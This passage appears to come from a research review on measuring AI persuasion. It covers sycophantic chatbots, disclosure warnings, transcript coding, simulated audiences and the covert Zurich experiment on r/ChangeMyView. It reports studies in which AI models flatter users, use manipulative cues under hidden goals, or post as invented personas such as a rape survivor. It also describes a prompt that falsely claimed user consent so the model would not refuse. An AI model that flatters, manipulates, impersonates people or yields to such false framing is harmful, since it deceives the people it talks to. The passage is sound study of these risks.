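Changing perceived fairness in another way would be a more convincing test. The researchers could tell a random half of participants that a panel of supporters and opponents had checked the chatbot's facts and found them accurate, provided this was true. If this also lowers the bias rating by 15 points and adds about 2 points of persuasion, perceived fairness becomes a more plausible explanation, although the check may also make the facts more credible. If it lowers the rating without adding persuasion, the compliment probably worked in some other way. Asking half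 the participants for their bias ratings before the final question about the charge, and the other half after it, would show whether the order affects the answers.

Even if fairness explains the gain, the researchers still need the exploitation contrast to show that the remark works better on people with more naive realism. With a standard deviation of 25 for the ratings and 20 for the shifts, they also need about 1,570 people per group to detect the 2-point gain, compared with about 45 per group to detect the 15-point fall in perceived bias. A small study could easily show that flattery makes a chatbot seem fairer without reliably showing whether it makes the chatbot more persuasive.

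### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that challenge

The closest evidence on the perceived-bias gap comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's views or conduct beyond what the facts support. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, describes three experiments with 3,285 participants, who discussed one of four political topics with chatbots built on four language models. Some chatbots validated the participants' views and others challenged them.

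People rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they preferred the sycophantic ones and chose to talk to them. After a short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, their attitudes were more extreme and they were more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, the kind of self-assessment Pronin and her colleagues used to demonstrate the bias blind spot.

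Naive realism predicts this pattern of ratings. The pattern would count as a perceived-bias gap only if independent raters found the two kinds of chatbot equally one-sided. A chatbot that tries to challenge people may also be less pleasant, and people may call it biased for that reason.

Accounts differ on whether the disagreeable chatbots made people less extreme. According to the preprint's abstract, they reduced extremity and certainty. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, a summary of news reports, says that the chatbots made people enjoy the conversation less "without reducing extremity". Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, say that such chatbots sometimes shifted attitudes and that standard models had no effect. The abstract is closest to the research, but a preprint can change between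 versions, and the effect may have appeared in only some of the experiments. It would be unwise to plan a study that assumes disagreeable chatbots moderate people's views.

Most usefully, Rathje and colleagues separated the sycophantic chatbots' validation from their presentation of facts. They found that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment. If this holds up, flattery may do little to change minds within a conversation but still increase a chatbot's influence by bringing people back, an effect that a test under forced exposure would miss.

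Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found a similar division in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while the rest recorded their own views. The model shifted opinions towards whichever position the researchers assigned it, and in a pro-feminist direction when they assigned none. Sycophancy shaped how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much they changed their minds. However, almost every conversation was sycophantic, so there were few others to compare them with.

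### Advice about conflicts and decisions

In politics, it is hard to tell when someone has become too sure of being right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) looked instead at personal conflicts, using posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the poster, 11 language models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

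Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot left people 1.04 points more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

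Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Sycophancy more strongly affected those who rated the adviser as more objective, both in their belief that they were in the right and in their reluctance to make amends. This result is in the *Science* article but not in the 2025 preprint of the same title, which reports only the other two experiments.

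This suggests that apparent objectivity makes flattery more effective, which is close to what an exploitation contrast would measure for naive realism. But the researchers did not assign perceived objectivity at random, and people who found a reply convincing may have called it objective afterwards. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so people who read them got less information as well as more praise.

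Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. Their results therefore show how the effects of approval and disapproval differ, but not how either compares with consulting nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann included that comparison. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing a sum with a stranger. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers who had predicted the results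 expected it to push them further apart.

The more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people together, but it did not leave them further apart than having no conversation at all. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot supplies enough information to offset its flattery.

Different comparisons could explain why these findings seem to conflict. Suppose people's average confidence in their own side of a dispute is 50 out of 100 without advice, 47 after talking to a sycophantic chatbot and 40 after talking to one that challenges them. The sycophantic chatbot then leaves people 7 points more confident than the challenging one does, but 3 points less confident than they would be without advice. Only the comparison with no advice shows what happens when people start to use a sycophantic chatbot. The subject probably matters too, since someone choosing an investment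 has more reason to welcome a fact they had overlooked than someone defending a political position.

The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. Participants in the decision experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In the other two projects, the alternative was a chatbot that challenged people or disapproved of them. People may prefer agreement to criticism and still dislike fawning, so an evaluator should test several levels of sycophancy.

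### Warnings as a second test

Ratings of bias show whether people think a chatbot is biased, but not whether they act on that belief. Researchers can test this more directly by warning people that the chatbot has instructions to argue for one side, since fair-minded people should then discount its arguments equally whether or not they agree with it.

Suppose researchers assign people to an agreeing or a disagreeing chatbot and warn a random half of each group. These are the average shifts towards the chatbot's position:

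| Chatbot | No warning (points) | Warning (points) | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Agreeing | 4 | 3.6 | 10% |

Naive realism would predict the difference between 50% and 10%, since people apply the warning mostly to the chatbot they already distrusted. Researchers should compare the share of each effect that the warning removes, as well as the number of points. A warning that halved effects of 10 and 4 points would remove 5 points from one and 2 from the other, which would look like a double standard even though people had treated both chatbots alike.

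No study discussed here reports this full comparison. Several have tested whether warnings work at all, and their results conflict.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure in July 2026, a week before a European Union rule began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A third received no disclosure, a third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the instructions cut the shift in opinion by half.

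This fits the *Science* experiments on sycophancy. In one of them, people got identical advice labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. They thought less of the advice when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave participants a more general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to emphasise one side. The warning reduced political persuasion by nearly half across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole. The study has not yet been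 peer reviewed.

Two other projects found that warnings did little. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026), 2,582 people in two experiments wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Some used an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side, and their attitudes moved towards its position. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but Naaman said in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* that "nothing helped".

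Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, and randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. In another group, more than half still chose a sponsored book after being warned that the chatbot would promote some products and seeing a "Sponsored" label on each of them.

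| Situation | What people learned | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political chatbot | It is an AI | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift |
| Political chatbot | It is an AI, and its instructions | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift |
| Political chatbot | Language models can be prompted to persuade | 8.4-point shift | About half as much |
| Writing assistant | It is biased | Attitudes move towards its position | No detectable reduction |
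| Shopping chatbot | It promotes some books, which have labels | 61.2% choose a sponsored book | 55.5% choose one |

The studies of political chatbots had no control group. If people would have moved 2 points without any persuasion, disclosing the instructions reduced the effect of persuasion from 10.6 points to 4.3, a fall of about 60%.

### Why the warning studies disagree

Chance does not seem to explain the conflict. The 5.7-point drop in the shopping experiment was not statistically significant, but its standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Measured against that baseline, halving the chatbot's effect would have meant a fall of around 20 points, which is well outside the interval. The estimate from the Overt version of "Just the Facts" is too imprecise to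 support either side.

The size of the original effect doesn't explain it either. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the writing assistant's influence at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. This is roughly 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, almost the same as the effect of the political chatbot whose influence fell by half.

Differences in wording can explain only part of the conflict. They can explain why a label that says "AI" has no effect on people who already know they are dealing with an AI, but not why the vague warning about language models worked when the more specific warning about sponsored books did not.

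The task probably matters more. In a political conversation, a person hears someone else's arguments and can dispute them, and people who had seen the chatbot's instructions did report more counterarguing. With a writing assistant, the biased argument becomes part of the person's own essay. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' view that people change their attitudes because they in effect write the biased opinions themselves. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Naaman similarly said of earlier research that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". A warning about persuasion may therefore do little for people who don't notice they are being persuaded.

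Shoppers had less reason to resist because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. These books were no worse on average than the rest, so someone who liked the sound of one lost little by taking it, and ignoring the label may have been sensible. Even so, after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar.

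The experiments also measure resistance differently. The shoppers made a real choice, whereas people warned about manipulation can report a smaller change of opinion just to look independent. One of the literacy experiments included a donation decision, but only as one of five questions in a combined score. Adding a costly choice to the political experiments, and reporting it separately, would show how much of the protection is real.

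Naive realism is another possible explanation. In the literacy experiments, the chatbot argued against nearly everyone's initial opinion, so the warning gave people a reason to keep their view and blame the disagreement on the chatbot's bias. Shoppers had no such view to defend. The writing assistant took a fixed side on each issue, so it must have agreed with some of the people who received the warning. If warnings work mainly against sources that people already want to dismiss, they would work in the political conversations and be less effective elsewhere.

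There is little evidence for this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people's initial support for the policy did not significantly change how the disclosure affected their anger and counterarguing, whereas naive realism predicts a stronger reaction among opponents. However, they chose policies on which people were easy to persuade, and the hostile media pilots suggest that perceived bias depends on strong feelings. A better test would use an issue people care about and warn them about both chatbots that agree with them and chatbots that disagree.

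## Coded transcripts and simulated audiences

A full comparison of warnings about chatbots that agree or disagree with the user would require exposing thousands of participants to attempts at persuasion. Two cheaper methods expose no new people to it. Researchers can code transcripts by counting how often a model tries a given tactic (its propensity), but this doesn't measure whether the attempts change what anyone believes or does (their efficacy). They can also use a simulated audience, in which a language model plays the person being persuaded. This could measure efficacy, but only if the simulated audience responds the way people do.

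### How coding works

Suppose researchers have 2,000 replies from a chatbot that opposes the driver charge, and want to know how often it discredits the charge's supporters. They would go through five steps:

1. Write a definition, with examples and near misses. "Supporters have fallen for the council's publicity" counts, but "supporters overestimate the fall in traffic" doesn't.
2. Have two people label the same sample of replies without consulting each other.
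3. Measure how well they agree, and revise the definition where they don't.
4. Train people, or prompt a model, to label the remaining replies, and check those labels against a fresh sample that people have labelled.
5. Report the share of replies that contain the tactic.

Percentage agreement is misleading when a tactic is rare. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators searched 50 news articles for nine "cognitive bias triggers", meaning passages likely to set off a mental shortcut in the reader. For one trigger, the appeal to what everyone else believes, they agreed on 45 of the 50 articles, or 90%. But one annotator found it in only three articles and the other in four, and two people marking articles at random at those rates would agree 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.90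 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average kappa across the nine triggers was 0.53.

Labelling errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a rater catches 90% of the replies that discredit the other side and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one chatbot actually does this in 10% of its replies and another in 2%, the reported rates will be 13.5% and 6.7%, so a fivefold difference will look about twofold. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for this by subtracting 5% from each reported rate and dividing by 0.90 − 0.05, which gives 10% and 2%. This works only if the rater makes the same errors with both chatbots.

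### Models as raters

Most recent projects use a language model as the rater because it can label thousands of replies cheaply. Fettach and De Bie tested how well six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, find the triggers that their annotators marked. They scored the models with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with missed triggers and false alarms.

| Task | Models, after ten worked examples | One annotator against the other |
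|---|---|---|
| Say which triggers an article contains | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Mark the passages that carry them | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.50 |

The models were nearly as good as people at naming the triggers in an article but less than half as good at locating them in the text. The first result overstates their ability, because one trigger, the repetition of a claim, appeared in 45 of the 50 articles, and a model that always reported it would rarely be wrong.

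The models overcounted appeals to authority, finding them in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the final human labels. The codebook counts a passage only if someone's credentials stand in for evidence, but the models often marked passages that only mentioned an expert or institution. In one article with no triggers, all six models flagged a sentence that cited a public health agency for a fact. The models had received a one-line definition of each trigger instead of the full codebook, so better instructions might reduce these errors.

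A model asked to find flattery of a user's objectivity could easily flag every "good question" and miss "most people can't look at this as calmly as you do". Researchers should have the model quote the passage it based each label on, so that a person can check whether the passage fits the definition.

*BAIT* leaves out confirmation bias. Fettach and De Bie reason that it depends on what a particular reader already believes, so no one can identify it from a passage alone. The same is true of text that exploits selective exposure or naive realism. A sentence that dismisses supporters of the charge as dupes would confirm Nadia's view of them but insult her brother. A rater who sees the reply but not the user's opinion can't tell which effect the sentence would have.

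### Bias triggers in covert comments

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, coded real attempts at persuasion. They used 1,532 comments that researchers had covertly posted through AI-run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A Llama 3.3 model labelled each comment for eight biases:

| Bias | What the rater looked for | Share of comments |
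|---|---|---|
| Availability | A vivid case used as evidence that something is common | 43.8% |
| Representativeness | A likelihood inferred from a stereotype or a neat story | 40.5% |
| Attribute substitution | An easy question answered in place of a hard one | 40.4% |
| Illusion of validity | Certainty that the evidence doesn't justify | 27.2% |
| Confirmation bias | Counterevidence suppressed or dismissed | 24.4% |
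| Law of small numbers | A general rule drawn from a few cases | 20.4% |
| Affect | Emotion in place of analysis | 19.8% |
| Base-rate neglect | Known frequencies ignored | 1.4% |

The paper's abstract lists confirmation bias first among the most common triggers, but by these counts it ranked fifth and appeared in fewer than a quarter of the comments.

The definition of confirmation bias matters more here than the ranking. Jaidka and Ahmed coded a comment as showing confirmation bias when its author dismissed evidence against their own argument. This is a fault in the comment's reasoning, whatever the reader believes. They did not count one-sided advocacy that never mentioned the other side, so a chatbot that told Nadia about only the five studies in which shops lost trade would not receive the label. The comments also disagreed with or corrected the person they addressed 93.3% of the time,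 as one would expect on that forum, so they are poorly suited to studying how a model might gain influence by agreeing with people.

Jaidka and Ahmed's two human raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.53 in *BAIT*. The procedures probably explain much of the difference. *BAIT*'s annotators chose labels themselves, while the two raters checked labels the model had already assigned, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently. Jaidka and Ahmed also revised their definitions after studying errors in 400 examples, then tested the revised definitions on the same 400. They acknowledge that the resulting accuracy of about 95% is an upper bound.

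The counts also don't show that the AI accounts relied on these eight biases unusually often. The comparison with human commenters, drawn from earlier studies of the forum, covers claims to authority and expressions of agreement or disagreement, but not the biases. People on the forum might generalise from vivid anecdotes just as much. Researchers also can't use the public archive to compare models, because it doesn't record which model or prompt produced each comment.

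### Manipulative cues and their effects

To learn whether a tactic works, researchers need transcripts and outcomes from the same conversations. Google DeepMind collected both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

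- Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues
- Gemini 3 Pro with the same hidden goal, no mention of manipulative cues, and instructions not to deceive or invent facts
- a set of static information cards, with no AI

A model then labelled every chatbot reply in the policy conversations for eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. The chatbot still had a hidden goal in the second case, so 8.8% isn't the rate for an ordinary assistant.

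The researchers measured efficacy in four ways, two based on beliefs and two on actions. One was the share of people who crossed to the other side, among those who began on the side that the chatbot or the cards argued against:

| Subject | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

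The cards were also one-sided, so these figures measure how much more persuasive a conversation was than reading, not how it compared with no persuasion. The three subjects are hard to compare because the health cards, which quoted reviews from supposed focus groups, moved people more than the other cards did. This made the chatbot look weaker on health.

On policy, telling the model to manipulate raised its rate of cues more than threefold but did not significantly change whether people switched sides, signed a petition or donated part of their bonus. The researchers conclude that there is "no clean mapping" between propensity and efficacy. The cues may still have had some effect, since with about 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between 46% and 49% runs from about 3 points lower to nearly 10 points higher. The instruction may also have led the model to make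 fewer good arguments, which would have offset any gain from the cues.

In health, the instruction did raise the share of people who switched, from 41% to 55%. But the researchers had checked their rater only on policy conversations and did not count cues in other domains, so it is unclear whether the cues caused the increase. Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

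Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those that maligned an outside group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings tended to change more. Of the eight cues, the last two come closest to exploiting naive realism, since both give people a reason to discount those who disagree with them. These correlations are only a promising lead, because the model chose when to use each cue and may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they examined.

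The labels are reliable only in easy cases. The DeepMind rater was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched people's labels only 57.3% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. Experts agreed with the model more often than with the lay raters, but even their agreement with the model was slight (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). People apparently don't share a firm idea of what counts as an appeal to fear.

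The rate of cues in coded transcripts can show that a model used a tactic, and that it did so more often under one instruction than another. A developer could reasonably act on that alone, because a chatbot that maligns its user's opponents is behaving badly whether or not anyone believes it. But the rate can't be used to estimate how much the model influenced people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also contains most of the data needed to calculate a perceived-bias gap. The researchers recorded each person's initial view, assigned the chatbot's side at random, and asked how far people agreed that it had given a "balanced and objective perspective". On policy topics, the average rating was 3.7 out of 5 for the chatbot given only a hidden goal and 3.5 for the one told to manipulate, although both argued for one side. These averages combine people who initially agreed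 with the chatbot's side and people who didn't. Researchers could separate the two groups with a few lines of code and no new participants.

### Willingness to persuade

Some persuasion is too dangerous to test on people, so FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures whether a model will attempt it. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. GPT-4o played a user who disagreed, and a separate copy of GPT-4o judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

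Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements, and about half also tried frequently with the clearly harmful ones. GPT-4o did so in 59 of 100 harmful cases, but it refused all 100 when the researchers reworded the same topics as requests for direct help. Its safeguards evidently worked better against helping with a harmful act than against persuading someone else to commit one.

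Such results go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them.

In the 2025 study, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages (kappa 0.66) when classifying whether each message was an attempt to persuade. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at one of three strengths, the judge identified the right strength 58% of the time. With a hundred strengths, its accuracy fell to 2%. These errors may be partly due to GPT-4o's writing, since a model probably can't produce persuasion of strength 37 on demand. Either way, a yes-or-no question about flattery is a safer measure for a coding scheme than a score out of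 100.

### Coding for the two biases

None of these projects coded for selective exposure or naive realism directly, but a modest change to the method would allow it. Researchers could send a chatbot the same question many times and vary only the user's stated opinion. Half the messages might begin "I'm against the driver charge" and half "I'm for the driver charge". Any systematic difference between the two sets of replies would then be a response to the user's opinion.

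For selective exposure, they could return to the ten equally good studies of driver charges and count which ones the chatbot brings up:

| User's stated view | Studies mentioned in which shops lost trade (of 5) | Studies mentioned in which they did not (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the charge | 4 | 1 |
| For the charge | 1 | 4 |

This chatbot gives each side the evidence that side would like to hear, although every statement it makes may be true. Researchers need the list of studies it could have mentioned, because they can't identify omissions from the transcript alone. Coders can also agree much more easily on whether a reply mentions a particular study than on whether it appeals to fear.

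For naive realism, raters could mark whether a reply describes the user as unusually objective, and whether it attributes disagreement to the other side's ignorance or bias. A chatbot that tells opponents of the charge that supporters are misled, and tells supporters that opponents are, is tailoring its account to its audience, while one that tells everyone that supporters are misled is only being partisan. Both counts measure how often the chatbot uses a tactic, and researchers would still need human participants to find out whether the tactic works.

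### Replacing the audience

Simulated audiences might let researchers measure persuasion without human participants. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had one model try to change another's view over several turns, and measured both how persuasive each model was and how easily it was persuaded. Researchers commonly score such tests by dividing the change in view by the largest change possible. If a simulated resident's support for the charge rises from 40 to 70 out of 100, the change is 30 of a possible 60 points, and the score is 0.5.

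Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both outperformed Claude 3 Haiku by 30%. But GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama, so the same persuader would look much more dangerous with Llama as the audience. The scores don't show which model responds more like people do, which makes it risky to use either as a stand-in for the public. Running the test 10,000 times doesn't help, because it only gives a precise estimate of how one model responds.

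*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion. In this theory, a sender chooses in advance what to reveal in each situation, and the receiver knows the sender's rule and updates her beliefs correctly. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that the driver charge would work, and will support it if her estimate rises to 50%. A chatbot always reports "promising" if the charge would work, and reports "promising" three times in seven if it wouldn't. She will hear "promising" with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and when she does, the chance that the charge would work is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. The chatbot therefore wins her support 60% of the time, twice as often as if it always told her whether the charge would work.

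Cheng and You turned collections of human persuasion into environments based on this theory. Leading models consistently achieved large gains in these environments, and even small models improved considerably after reinforcement learning (training that rewards success).

The resident in the example has neither bias. She never avoids information, and she allows fully for the chatbot's slant. Her behaviour is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a substitute for that of real people. It shows how far a chatbot can move a perfect reasoner by choosing carefully what to reveal. Any further shift among real people must have another cause, such as a failure to notice the slant.

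Automated tests also disagree about which models are persuasive. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published methods on the same 15 models, including an adaptation of *Persuade Me if You Can*. Seven models came first on at least one method, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight methods with consistent scores, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, but the tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with each other.

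Refusals were part of the reason, since models that refused only some tasks lowered the agreement between methods by about a quarter. If a model refuses half its tasks and moves the audience 10 points in the rest, it scores 5 when refusals count as zero and 10 when researchers leave them out. An evaluator should report both scores, because the first reflects how persuasive the model would be in ordinary use and the second reflects how persuasive it can be when it complies.

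### Where simulated and real audiences differ

The DeepMind researchers repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants and counted cues in the same way:

| Chatbot's instructions | Replies with cues, real people | Replies with cues, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The chatbot was more than twice as manipulative with simulated people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse, though they note that simulation let them prompt the chatbot more aggressively than they could have with people. A third simulated group, in which the chatbot only had to help the user decide, had a manipulation rate of 1.9%, so false alarms by the rater can't explain much of the gap. Simulated audiences can therefore exaggerate even propensity, which doesn't depend only on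 the chatbot.

Simulated participants can exaggerate susceptibility more directly, because someone has to tell the model how to behave. DeepMind assigned its simulated participants either low or high expertise and either low or high resistance, and told those with low resistance that they tend to accept the chatbot's advice. This is harmless when the aim is to collect varied replies, but if the researchers had measured changes of opinion, they would largely have been measuring the effect of their own instructions.

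Comparisons with human data are only partly reassuring. Bozdag and colleagues report that their results agree with human judgments from earlier studies. But a review cited by Dementaviciute and colleagues found strong agreement only for methods that score the arguments themselves. Results were mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour, which are the methods a test of exploitation would need.

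### Can a simulated person be biased?

A language model told to play Nadia will probably choose the shopkeepers' chatbot and call the newspaper's chatbot slanted. This would show that the model can reproduce the behavior expected of someone like Nadia. It wouldn't show that the model can predict what real people would do in a new situation, and the reasons for doubt are different for selective exposure and naive realism.

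Selective exposure depends on consequences that a simulated person doesn't experience, such as discomfort and a wasted evening. A model will usually keep responding for as long as the software sends it messages, so whether it leaves the conversation depends on its prompt. Simulated naive realism may lack conviction. A model can produce statements in character that it sees the facts objectively, but it may abandon that position at the first good argument, which a person would not do.

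For an evaluator, it doesn't matter whether the model really feels discomfort or conviction, provided that its choices and ratings match people's. Matching their average is not enough. Recall the example in which flattery of the reader's objectivity worked better on people with a strong bias, and compare it with a simulated audience:

| Group | People: fitted message | People: neutral message | Simulated: fitted message | Simulated: neutral message |
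|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias | 9 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Weak bias | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The simulation estimates the average effect of both messages correctly, but it gives an exploitation contrast of 0 points when the true contrast is 3. A model that treats all its characters much alike would produce this error, while one that plays them as caricatures would overstate the contrast.

A better validation would test whether the simulation reproduces how each bias varies. Simulated people should prefer agreeable articles by roughly two to one, not every time. The preference should be stronger on issues tied to their values, and it should reverse when they are preparing to debate an opponent, as Hart and colleagues found. Testing for the reversal is especially informative because a model that has only learned to stay in character would keep choosing its character's side. For naive realism, supporters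 and opponents of the charge should disagree about the slant of an identical transcript, as the students in the hostile media experiment did about the news. The disagreement should largely disappear on subjects that neither group cares about.

Passing these checks would still not be conclusive, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of these well-known experiments. The decisive test is to record the simulation's predictions for an experiment with no published results, then run the experiment on people and compare. Researchers should repeat the simulation with several models and several wordings of each character's description, because a result that depends on one wording is unlikely to reflect how people behave.

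Even an inaccurate simulation can be useful if its errors are consistent. Suppose researchers have 40 flattering remarks to test, and the exploitation contrast in the simulation averages 6 points. They pick ten remarks at random and test them on people. For those ten, the simulated average is 6.5 points and the human average is 2, so the simulation overstates the contrast by 4.5. Their best estimate for all 40 remarks is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 points. This correction improves on the human result alone only if remarks that produce larger contrasts in the simulation also tend to produce larger contrasts in people. The human experiment would still need about 5,600 participants to detect an average contrast of 3 points across the ten remarks.

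## Consent, deception and debriefing

Human experiments on these biases need thousands of volunteers, and what researchers tell them may change the results. If the consent form says the study is about whether people prefer chatbots that agree with them, Nadia may pick the newspaper's chatbot to show that she has an open mind. If it says the study is about seeing bias in opponents, she may rate that chatbot more kindly. If the form mentions neither, she hasn't consented to having her biases tested, let alone exploited.

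Researchers can run a pilot to measure how much an honest consent form would distort the results. They could give a random half of participants a form that names the bias and the other half a vaguer one. Suppose that, among people who pick a political chatbot, 64% choose their own side after the vague form and 57% after the explicit one. Detecting that difference would require about 760 such people per group. If a pilot of that size finds almost no difference, there is little reason to conceal the purpose. The decision is harder when disclosure does change behaviour. In 2025, it emerged that one team had avoided this problem by telling its participants nothing.

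### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people who post an opinion award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich replied to posts through AI-run accounts without telling the posters, the forum's moderators or Reddit. The university has declined to name the researchers.

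Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three treatments, which they assigned to posts at random. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the "community aligned" treatment, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In the personalised treatment, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Each time, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

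The researchers' instructions for guessing these personal details falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that the model therefore did not need to consider ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably included this claim to keep the model from refusing. The instructions appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

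Many of the replies relied on invented identities and experiences. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reports that accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Jaidka and Ahmed, who coded the comments for bias triggers, found that 42.9% of them claimed a social, professional or personal identity.

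The draft gives these success rates:

| Treatment | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

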